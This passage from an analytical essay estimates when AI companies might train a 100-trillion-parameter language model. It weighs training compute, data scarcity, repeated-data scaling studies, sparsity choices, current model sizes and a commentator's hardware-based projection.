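OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 shows that a bigger model may not be worth this sacrifice. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at 15 times the per-token price of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, and withdrew it within months. Lockwood concludes that building huge systems to train huge models isn't worth the effort, and that companies built the latest ones mainly because they had already committed the money. But if Nesov is right about Mythos 5, Anthropic has since trained a model with about twice the compute he assigns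 to the GPT-4.5 generation, so companies haven't given up on larger runs. They do have to justify each one against other uses of the same chips.

### Cerebras's estimate of $1.6 billion

Cerebras gives a much lower estimate, that 1,000 of its CS-2 machines could train a brain-sized model in a year for about $1.6 billion (reported in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the compute at 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

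That figure appears to be five times too high. The inputs they quote multiply to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which corresponds to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each machine. The lower figure also fits the amount of training data. Cerebras assumed a training set the size of GPT-3's, which Darklight put at 500 billion tokens. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, so 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cover about 270 billion tokens, while 8 × 10^26 would cover 1.3 trillion.

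Either way, the model would be trained on very little data for its size. With 270 billion tokens, it would have one token for every 370 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal run would need 7,500 times as much data and therefore 7,500 times as much compute. It would cost $12 trillion at Cerebras's price and take 7,500 years on the same machines.

The $1.6 billion for the cheaper version would pay to train a network with 100 trillion parameters on about as much data as GPT-3. When Cerebras announced its system in 2021, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that the company had tested it with "synthetic parameters" but had not trained a model.

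## Training data

With compute-optimal training, a brain-sized model would need 2,000 trillion tokens if it were dense, 1,500 trillion at 8x sparsity and 800 trillion at 30x. Nesov assumes that a leading company can collect about 200 trillion unique tokens. Even at 30x sparsity, the model would need four times that much. Companies can cover part of the gap by training on the same data more than once, and they can also use their compute to train a larger model on fewer tokens.

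### How much data exists

In the Epoch AI study *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that, if trends continued, training sets would become as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) puts the stock of high-quality human text at about 400 trillion tokens. A brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would need twice that amount, and a dense one would need five times that amount.

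Much of the web is of little use for training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 280 trillion tokens of raw web text. A strict quality filter keeps 2.4% of it, or about 7 trillion tokens. In late 2024, the largest training sets of known size had 15 and 18 trillion tokens. Nesov guessed at the time that at least 50 trillion tokens of raw web text had some value. He later gave a figure of 200 trillion, but suggested that perhaps half of it would be something other than text, such as video.

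It is unclear how much those other tokens would help. The independent writer Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that training on several kinds of data has been useful but has not much changed how quickly models improve with scale. If video teaches a model little about language and reasoning, the effective supply is closer to 100 trillion tokens, and the sparsest version would need eight times that amount.

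The supply could also be larger than Nesov assumes. Companies don't publish the size of their training sets, and one commenter pointed out that they may have collected a lot of code from the people who use their products. But waiting for more public text won't help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that each year web text grows 3% while pretraining compute quadruples.

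### What repetition buys

The standard result on repeated data comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the study found that repeating data for up to about four epochs was almost as good as using fresh data, and that useful gains continued to about 16 epochs and ended at 40. Four epochs of 200 trillion tokens would supply the 800 trillion that the version with 30x sparsity needs. The version with 8x sparsity would need 7.5 epochs, and the dense version would need 10.

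Experiments since that study show that repeating data too many times can make a model worse, whereas in the study's formula repetition at worst stops helping. The model overfits, which means that it learns the peculiarities of its training data and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many epochs, and one with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so makes memorizing harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, error fell steadily as models grew to as much as 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much data.

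Kim and colleagues' fitted curve levels off as models grow, though, so there is a limit to how well even an infinitely large model would do with 200 million tokens. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models was enough to beat that limit. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of large models, averaging and weight decay.

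If that gain carried over to the largest training runs, 200 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 1,000 trillion are with ordinary training. That would be enough for the version with 30x sparsity, but the method takes far more compute than ordinary training, and compute is also scarce at that size. A company that used the method might also train several smaller models instead of a single brain-sized one.

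*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the effect of repeating data in finer detail. It trained dense models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size trained on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

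They express the cost in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of unseen text with the help of the model's predictions. A better model needs fewer bits. The cost of repetition follows a simple rule:

extra error in bits per byte ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

A compute-optimal dense model trained for four epochs has a z of about 0.6 and an extra error of about 0.01, which fits the finding that training for four epochs adds almost no error. For a dense brain-sized model trained for ten epochs on 200 trillion unique tokens, z is 9 × 100 ÷ 200, or 4.5, and the extra error is about 0.10. The second estimate extrapolates from models less than 1/250,000 the size, so it is useful mainly for comparing one version with another.

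### Sparse models and repeated data

For a sparse model, the extra error after four epochs depends on whether all parameters count or only the active ones. For the version with 30x sparsity, it would be 0.03 if all 100 trillion parameters count, but less than 0.001 if only the 3.3 trillion active ones do.

Experiments by Jha and colleagues suggest that data needs depend on a model's total parameters rather than its active ones. They trained dense and mixture-of-experts (sparse) models with the same number of active parameters on the same total number of tokens, but varied how many of those tokens were unique. With 80 million active parameters, the dense models could repeat their data about eight times before getting noticeably worse, while the sparse models began to get worse at four. At 32 repetitions, the sparse models had lost their advantage and did worse than the dense ones.

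Repetition did more damage to sparser models. It affected a dense model with 200 million parameters about as strongly as it did sparse models with 80 million active parameters and 158 to 244 million in total. Jha and colleagues found that a likely cause is the routing component, whose assignment of tokens to experts settles early in training, so each expert is repeatedly trained on the same small part of the data and memorizes it.

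Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem. With enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even when the data repeated more than 64 times, though no method fully matched training on fresh data.

Four epochs is therefore near the point where repeating data starts to make a sparse model worse, and the harm would probably be modest. Chai and Xiong trained their models without weight decay or dropout, so their formula may overstate the harm. A shortage of data makes a brain-sized model with 30x sparsity somewhat worse but doesn't prevent a company from training one. The shortage is a bigger problem for the versions that need 7.5 or ten epochs.

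### Dividing a shortfall between epochs and model size

A company with a fixed amount of compute can also reduce repetition by making the model larger, since doubling the active parameters halves the number of tokens it can afford. If a compute-optimal run would need s times the unique data available, then:

increase in active parameters × number of epochs = s

Nesov divides the shortfall equally, so each factor is the square root of s. He applies this to a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP at 30x sparsity:

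Compute-optimal model: 3.7 trillion active parameters, 900 trillion tokens

Shortfall: 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5

Each factor: √4.5 ≈ 2.1

Active parameters: 3.7 trillion × 2.1 ≈ 7.9 trillion

Total parameters: 7.9 trillion × 30 ≈ 240 trillion

Training data: 2.1 epochs of 200 trillion unique tokens

With unlimited data, the best model for this run would have about 110 trillion total parameters, which is already brain-sized. The shortage of data more than doubles that number. For a smaller run, the shortage can close most of the gap between the best model's size with unlimited data and brain size. With 6 × 10^27 FLOP and 30x sparsity, the best model would have about 60 trillion total parameters with unlimited data and 96 trillion under Nesov's rule.

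The rule also shows how much compute would lead a company to choose a model with exactly 100 trillion total parameters.

| Version | Tokens with unlimited data | Tokens under Nesov's rule, including repeats | Epochs | Compute with unlimited data, FLOP | Compute under Nesov's rule, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,000 trillion | 430 trillion | 2.2 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| 8x sparsity | 1,500 trillion | 390 trillion | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 2.9 × 10^28 |
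| 30x sparsity | 800 trillion | 320 trillion | 1.6 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

Scarce data therefore lowers the compute at which a brain-sized model becomes the sensible choice, by a factor of 2.5 at 30x sparsity and more for the other versions. But the model is also weaker than it would be with unlimited data, because it is trained on less than half as many tokens, some of them repeated. The extra parameters partly make up for the missing data. If a company announces a model with 100 trillion parameters, people can't tell from that number alone how much of the size is due to abundant compute and how much to a shortage of data.

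### Where the rule comes from

Nesov took the rule from measurements in a May 2026 paper, almost certainly *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues. They trained hundreds of dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. They added a penalty for overfitting to the usual Chinchilla formula for prediction error. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions of the data and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Under their formula, a larger model trained for fewer epochs is better beyond a certain amount of compute.

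They then trained models with the parameter and epoch counts that competing formulas predicted would work best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 20.4. (Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, and lower is better.) Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model had a perplexity of 17.7.

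Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the earlier study's baseline, which came from another team's training runs and fitted that study's own runs poorly. When they refitted it, the two analyses agreed.

An equal division matches some of their results. One test used 3 × 10^19 FLOP and 500 million unique tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run would have 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, which is 20 times the number of unique tokens. With strong weight decay, their formula gave 2.5 billion parameters and four epochs, so the 20-fold shortfall was split almost equally between a model five times larger and four times as many epochs. With ordinary weight decay, it gave 5 billion parameters, ten times the compute-optimal size, and only two epochs. The equal split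 thus depends on strong weight decay, which companies would have good reason to use, since it reduced perplexity in this test from 18.2 to 16.6.

The rule is less well supported for a shortfall of 4.5. Nesov noted that the paper has no measurements for shortfalls this mild and that its experiments used around 10^19 FLOP, about a billionth of the compute in his example.

Chai and Xiong's measurements do cover mild shortfalls, and they suggest a different result. With a fixed supply of unique data, the best models had 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, close to the 25 that was best with fresh data. A shortfall of 4.5 would then be met almost entirely by repeating the data for about 3.6 to 4.4 epochs, and the model would be at most about a quarter larger than with unlimited data. The run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would produce a model with 110 to 140 trillion total parameters instead of 240 trillion.

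In Chai and Xiong's fit, a company that ignored the harm from repeating data and chose the smaller model would lose at most 0.002 bits per byte. The smaller model would be the better product because it is also cheaper to run. This holds only up to five or six epochs. Beyond that, Chai and Xiong agree with Lovelace and colleagues that extra compute should go into larger models trained for fewer epochs.

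The evidence for Nesov's rule is strongest when data falls short by a factor of about 20, but for a brain-sized model with 30x sparsity it would fall short by a factor of four at most. Scarce data probably makes the best model larger, but at this size the increase may be closer to 20% than to a doubling.

### Sparsity and the token ratio

Nesov's projection of 240 trillion parameters also assumes 30x sparsity, which is less attractive when data is scarce. He estimates that with unlimited data, a model with 8x sparsity matches a dense model trained with three times the compute, and a model with 30x sparsity matches one trained with six times the compute. But the 30x model needs twice as many tokens per active parameter as the 8x model, so it runs out of unique data sooner. Nesov accepts that high sparsity helps less in that case. Jha and colleagues found that each repetition of the data also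 harms sparser models more.

If a company chose 8x sparsity for the run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, Nesov's rule would give the model 9.4 trillion active parameters and only 75 trillion in total. The same compute and data can therefore produce a model larger or smaller than the brain, depending on sparsity, a design choice unrelated to the brain.

The number of tokens needed per parameter is also disputed. A commenter on Nesov's projection recommended the Farseer scaling law, a newer formula in which large training runs need considerably more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla implies. He conceded that a Chinchilla-style formula explains more than 99% of the variation in Farseer's own data. But that formula is consistently off at both ends of the range, and he calculated that this pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance. He was not sure that Farseer, which has nine adjustable constants compared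 with Chinchilla's five, was the right replacement.

Nesov replied that he relies on neither formula, only on measured ratios and his assumption that they stay roughly stable. The Farseer experiments went only to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so they can't show what happens at 10^28. However, Nesov had earlier read Meta's Llama 3 report as showing that the ratio rises by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the ratio would rise by about 46%, from his current figure of 240 tokens per active parameter at 4 × 10^25 FLOP to 350 at 2 × 10^28.

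If the model's size is fixed, the amount of data it needs rises in proportion to the ratio. A brain-sized model with 30x sparsity would need almost 1,200 trillion tokens instead of 800 trillion. If compute is fixed instead, a higher ratio calls for a smaller model, but it also increases the data shortfall, which under Nesov's rule makes the model larger again. These two effects nearly cancel, so the projected model shrinks only from 240 trillion total parameters to about 215 trillion.

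### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Companies can also try to produce more data, most cheaply by presenting the same text differently. Chai and Xiong split repeated text into tokens at different places each time, so the model never trained on quite the same sequence twice. This lowered error by 0.15 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raised it slightly at four, so it would not help a brain-sized model that needs only a few epochs.

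AI models can in principle write unlimited synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues list it among the ways progress might continue after human text runs short. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language. A model that writes its own training data also has no new source of facts, although it can restate what it knows in more useful forms.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that a model can benefit from another model's output. They trained a model with 300 million parameters to imitate the average of eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the improvement from averaging. More surprisingly, a model trained to imitate a single model of its own size made better predictions than its teacher. These gains come from learning more from the same 200 million tokens. Nobody has shown that they would continue if a company tried to turn 200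 trillion tokens into 800 trillion.

Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on human text in the same way, because the model produces its own attempts at a problem. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The attempts may contain a huge number of tokens, but the model learns much less per token from them than from human text. In pretraining, the model can learn from its error on every token. If a program only marks a 100,000-token attempt right or wrong, the grade carries at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning can make a pretrained model much more capable, but its tokens can't simply be added to the 200 trillion.

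### How much data a person needs

People learn language from far less text than any of these models. BabyLM, a dataset similar in scale to the language a child encounters, has about 100 million words according to Gwern, or roughly 130 million tokens. Nesov's figure of 200 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as large. Even someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 70 years would read only about 8 billion tokens.

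Gwern is unconvinced by the objection that people also see, hear and touch things, and so receive far more data than text provides, because most of that data is redundant. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives an enormous number of bits but sees nearly the same picture throughout. He estimates that an image contains about as much information as a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If every waking second of a 70-year life brought an entirely new image worth 1,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, still less than 1% of 200 trillion. He adds that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be strange if sensory data explained why human learning is efficient.

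He also rejects the idea that children learn quickly because they choose their own lessons, since a child may watch the same video hundreds of times. He doesn't think the brain has a much better learning rule either, because every biologically plausible rule proposed so far performs no better than the one used to train neural networks, and usually worse. These arguments weaken the rival explanations but don't rule them out. The brain may, for example, use a rule that nobody has thought of yet.

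### Whether size explains human learning

Gwern's own explanation is that the brain learns from little data because it has vastly more parameters than it needs. Larger models already learn more from each piece of data than smaller ones. He suggests that this trend continues far beyond the sizes developers have tried, and that a big enough network, trained in the right way, would stop memorizing and find the general rules behind its data. Byrnes similarly suggests that spare capacity helps a brain keep track of tentative guesses.

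This idea is based on "grokking", an effect researchers found in small networks trained on arithmetic. The network first memorizes every answer in its training set and fails on almost every new problem. If training continues long enough, it sometimes begins to solve the new problems too, because it has found a general method. Weight decay makes this more likely. It constantly pulls parameters towards zero, which favors a simpler solution because memorizing takes large, precise parameters.

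Gwern proposes to cause this in a language model by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. High rates would push the model out of solutions that rely on memorization ("catapulting"), and low rates would let it settle into better ones. The model would be dense, with more than 10 trillion and possibly more than 100 trillion parameters, and would train on a small, varied text dataset on the scale of BabyLM.

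If Gwern is right, neither data nor compute would prevent the training of a dense brain-sized model. One epoch of 130 million tokens on a model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 100 trillion × 130 million). The compute reportedly used to train GPT-4 would be enough for 250 epochs. The main difficulty would be time, since he expects the method to need a long series of steps that extra chips could do little to shorten.

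The experiments on scarce data give this idea limited support. Kim and colleagues confirmed that large models can learn more from the same data if weight decay is strong enough. But their best recipe reduced the data needed by a factor of only about five, whereas models train on tens of thousands to more than a million times as much text as a person encounters. Their curve for single models also levels off as the models get larger.

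Gwern could answer that the researchers tested conditions far from those he describes. Their largest model had seven parameters per token of unique data, while a brain-sized model trained on BabyLM would have 750,000. They also didn't use his learning-rate schedule, and they judged models mainly by average prediction error. He expects the kind of model he proposes to do badly on that measure for most of its training, and perhaps afterwards, because it would remember few facts.

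This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a failed experiment might only have used the wrong settings or stopped too early. Gwern himself notes two facts that fit poorly with it: people can lose half their brain in early childhood and still develop well, and intelligence depends less on brain size than one would expect. If people learn efficiently because they have spare parameters, then even half a brain must have enough of them.

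He suggests several tests that need much less compute than training a brain-sized model. One is to train small language models on arithmetic and measure them only on the hardest problems, such as the top 0.1%. If catapulting works, error on those problems should fall faster as models grow than it does with ordinary training, even if the average score is worse at first. Researchers could then look inside the network to see whether it had replaced memorized shortcuts with a correct algorithm.

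Another test is whether an unusual learning-rate schedule makes small image classifiers harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Gwern says few other theories predict this, so a large improvement would be strong evidence. A third test would train ever larger models on one fixed dataset to find the size at which they stop learning more from it. Kim and colleagues have begun this with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but Gwern knows of essentially no such research above 10 trillion parameters.

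His proposal has had little public scrutiny. Goedecke found one online discussion of it, and all twelve comments were about whether brains resemble neural networks.

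## When a 100-trillion-parameter model could appear

A brain-sized model could appear in 2028 if the largest AI companies greatly increase the sparsity of their models, or in 2030 or 2031 if models keep growing at their average rate since GPT-4. Model sizes here and below are total parameter counts unless marked as active.

### How large models are now

The largest published size among the main language models of 2026 is 2.8 trillion parameters. A brain-sized model would have about 36 times as many. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish sizes, so the figures for their models are estimates or rumors.

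| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4.8 (xAI) | 2.5 trillion | – | Stated by Elon Musk |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | Disclosed |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | About 1 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
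| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | About 5 trillion | – | Industry estimate |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | About 8 trillion | – | Industry estimate |
| Unnamed model (ByteDance) | Up to 10 trillion | – | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10 trillion | – | Rumor |
| GPT-6.2, or "Bel" (OpenAI) | 12 trillion | – | Rumor |

Published model sizes have grown quickly. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Alibaba was among the first Chinese developers to pass one trillion parameters, in September 2025. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was nearly three times that size. Microsoft's model also shows that 2.8 trillion parameters is well within reach. *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (Exame, 2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained it in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, about 4% of what a one-gigawatt site can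 power.

The estimates for Anthropic's models come from the Financial Times, which also reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it.

Such estimates have wide margins of error. Alan D. Thompson, who maintains a table of AI models, says that when he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, the real figure could be from 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with the wider margin Epoch AI uses.

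Some estimates of model size also depend on the hardware a model is supposed to run on. A comment on *my picture of the present in ai* puts an OpenAI model code-named Spud at 6 to 7 trillion parameters, because at 8 bits each they would fill about half the memory of a GB200 rack. It puts Anthropic's Mythos at 10 trillion, partly because Google's much larger TPU pods would have room for it. Estimates like these can't independently confirm a forecast that also starts from hardware.

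The OpenAI rumors are weaker still. In August, 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a claim that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month, has 10 trillion parameters. IT之家's *AI竞赛升温* (2026) then cited a single X account for the claim that OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel, a model with more than 10 trillion parameters. By the end of October, anonymous leakers were calling Bel GPT-6.2 and saying it had 12 trillion, according to 梦瑶's *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* (2026). Even if they are right, Bel is only about an eighth the size of a brain-sized model.

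A model in training may also never be released. In April 2026, Musk said that xAI was training a model with 10 trillion parameters. In July he announced one with 2 trillion (*Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, 2026), and in September he said Grok 4.8 had 2.5 trillion (IT之家, *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿*, 2026). By 10 November, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining but was still unreleased, and Musk was predicting that Grok 5 would beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). The 10-trillion-parameter model could be Grok 5, or xAI could have dropped it.

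### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that the largest models will keep growing at their average rate since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a rumored 1.8 trillion parameters. About three years later, in spring 2026, the largest models had perhaps 8 to 10 trillion:

From 1.8 to 8 trillion: about 1.6x a year

From 1.8 to 10 trillion: about 1.75x a year

If model size grows 1.6x a year from 8 trillion parameters, it would reach 100 trillion, the size of a brain, in 5.4 years, in late 2031. Growth of 1.75x a year from 10 trillion would take 4.1 years, until mid-2030. The rumored 12 trillion for GPT-6.2 fits the same trend and gives late 2030. If only models with published sizes count, the starting point is Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and the same growth rates give 2033 or 2034.

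This forecast rests on two unconfirmed data points. If Mythos 5 has half the estimated 8 trillion parameters, growth since GPT-4 would be only 1.3x a year, and a brain-sized model would arrive in about 2038. If it has twice the estimate, growth would be 2x a year, and the model would arrive near the end of 2028.

Growth has also been very uneven, and model sizes fell after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size, though its author didn't expect the decline to last. A trend starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 shows growth of about 5x a year, which would put a brain-sized model around the end of 2027. Much of that growth was a recovery from the decline, so it is a poor guide to the next few years.

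OpenAI's own measurements show a similar pause and recovery. In November 2026 it published its models' prediction error after pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, but huge improvements in GPT-6.2 and again in OpenAI's next internal model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the pattern may result from how OpenAI measured the error, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Prediction error also depends on data and training methods, so these results are only indirect evidence about model size.

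### Nesov's projection

Nesov instead bases his estimate on hardware. For each year, he assumes a sparsity ratio, calculates the best model a leading company could train with its pretraining budget and 200 trillion unique tokens, and checks that the racks available that year could run it at his target speed.

| Year of model | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most the racks could run |
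|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8x | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 8x | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 30x | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 30x | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 30x | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 30x | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | Not estimated |

These are one commentator's estimates, not any AI company's plans, and they are based on analysts' figures for data centers and on Nvidia's plans.

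On this projection, the largest models pass 100 trillion parameters between 2027 and 2028. In a footnote, Nesov adds that a 2027 model with 30x sparsity would have 3.2 trillion active parameters and 96 trillion in total, which is effectively brain-sized. He leaves it out of his main projection because 2027 racks could run only 83 trillion parameters at his target speed.

Nesov's figure of 10 trillion parameters for 2026 agrees with the outside estimates, but those are too uncertain, and some too dependent on the same hardware reasoning, to test it well. His compute figures have better support. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days. If these were Blackwell chips running at 40% of their top FP8 speed, the run took 1.6 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the 1.3 × 10^27 that Nesov assigns to a 2026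 model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, expected the next model to use 400,000 GPUs. That is about one gigawatt of chips, which matches Nesov's assumption for 2027, although Huang didn't say when the run would start.

### Why the two dates differ

Nesov's figure for total parameters rises eightfold between 2027 and 2028, from 30 trillion to 240 trillion. Active parameters only double, and the rest of the increase comes from raising sparsity from 8x to 30x, which multiplies the total by almost four. Scarce data makes each model even larger.

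The next table separates these effects by keeping Nesov's compute for each year and varying the other two assumptions. The figures are total parameters in trillions.

| Year | 30x sparsity, scarce data | 30x sparsity, unlimited data | 8x sparsity, scarce data | 8x sparsity, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96 | 61 | 30 | 23 |
| 2028 | 240 | 110 | 75 | 42 |
| 2029 | 650 | 220 | 210 | 84 |
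| 2030 | 790 | 250 | 250 | 94 |
| 2031 | 1,400 | 370 | 450 | 140 |

In the last column, models pass 100 trillion parameters between 2030 and 2031, about the same time as in the simple trend, so Nesov's compute figures don't conflict with it. His date is earlier because he expects companies to change how they build models. The change in sparsity matters most, since 30x sparsity gives 2028 with or without a data shortage. At 8x sparsity, the date is 2029 if scarce data increases model size as much as Nesov's rule implies, and it could be up to two years later if the effect is weaker.

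New server racks make the change possible. Nesov calculates that a leading company's compute in 2024 was best suited to a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, but servers at the time could run at most 1.3 trillion at a good speed. This may partly explain why models shrank after GPT-4. Blackwell racks raised the limit to more than 20 trillion, and the largest models grew again. Nvidia's Kyber rack would raise it to 442 trillion, which leaves plenty of room for 30x sparsity.

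High sparsity is already common among models with published sizes. The ratio is 35x for MAI-Base-2, 34x for Qwen4-Max and about 20x for Ergo and Mistral Large 4. Nesov nevertheless assumes 8x, roughly GPT-4's rumored ratio, for the largest models until 2027. He argues that Chinese developers choose high sparsity because they lack the compute to train and serve models with more active parameters. A shortage of compute could also explain Microsoft's choice, given how few chips it used.

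But his date depends on the sparsity ratio that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which nobody outside those companies knows. If their models already have 30x sparsity, a model with 10 trillion parameters has only about 330 billion active ones. Sparsity would then not give those companies another fourfold increase in total size, and the slower trend would be the better guide.

### What a one-year delay would do

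Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model needs Kyber racks, which may arrive a year late. Without them, it could not appear until 2029. A brain-sized model could still appear sooner, because five ordinary Rubin racks can run one at only slightly below Nesov's target speed.

A delay in building data centers would matter more at low sparsity. If a company had to train its 2028 model with the compute Nesov expects for 2027, the model would have 96 trillion parameters at 30x sparsity, which is still about brain-sized. At 8x sparsity, it would have 30 trillion instead of 75 trillion, and the first model above 100 trillion would appear in 2030 instead of 2029. The date forecast from the trend would also be a year later for each year in which models don't grow.

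### Why a company might choose a smaller model

Nesov thinks the largest models will be close to the limits set by compute and racks. Most of the cost of running a model depends on its active parameters and the caches for its conversations, so he sees little reason to restrict total parameters until they start to slow the model down.

His projected models have more active parameters, though, so they would cost more to run. He estimates the 2028 model's price from that of Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and which he assumes is the 2026 model in his table. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters, but he calculates that each FLOP will be 1.8 times cheaper on Rubin than on a GB200. The price would therefore be 3.3 times as high, or about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. He adds that Anthropic's margin on Mythos 5 is probably large,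 so the real price could be lower.

Few customers need the largest model for everyday work. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks and reserves its newest Fable and Mythos models for especially demanding ones. The largest models are even harder to sell profitably by subscription, because the company charges a fixed monthly price however much work the model does. xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that carries out long tasks for subscribers, attracted more than 600,000 daily users by late October 2026. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports that Musk then called the cost of serving it "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and xAI cut users' weekly limits.

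Speed is another reason to keep models small, particularly for agents that may call a model hundreds of times in one task. Amazon's Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second, or 2,200 with an additional text-generation chip (eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*). Even at its maximum speed, a brain-sized model on five Rubin racks would take about five times as long as the standard version of Ergo to write the same answer. Ergo is also cheaper to use, at $1 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Mythos 5.

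Better training can also substitute for size. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, but Amazon says its base model predicts unseen code slightly better than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, and predicts documents almost as well. These are Amazon's own tests on private data, and the differences are tiny. If the results hold up, Amazon matched a rival on prediction with a model less than half the size. OpenAI's chart also supports this, since its models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining error barely changed. Thezvi credits the progress of those years almost entirely to training done after pretraining and to models that reason before answering.

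A company with plenty of compute may also prefer to add active parameters. Nesov notes that for a fixed number of total parameters, a model with more active parameters is better, although it takes more compute to train and run. With his 2028 compute budget, the company could choose the 75-trillion-parameter model at 8x sparsity over the 240-trillion-parameter model at 30x.

Governments and agreements between companies could also limit model size. Chang reports that Anthropic suspended global access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls. A company that can't sell its largest model abroad has less reason to build a larger one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the chart of prediction errors to propose the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common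 limits. A limit on prediction error would remove much of the benefit of a larger pretraining run, though it would not cap parameters directly.

### When a model could use 100 trillion parameters per token

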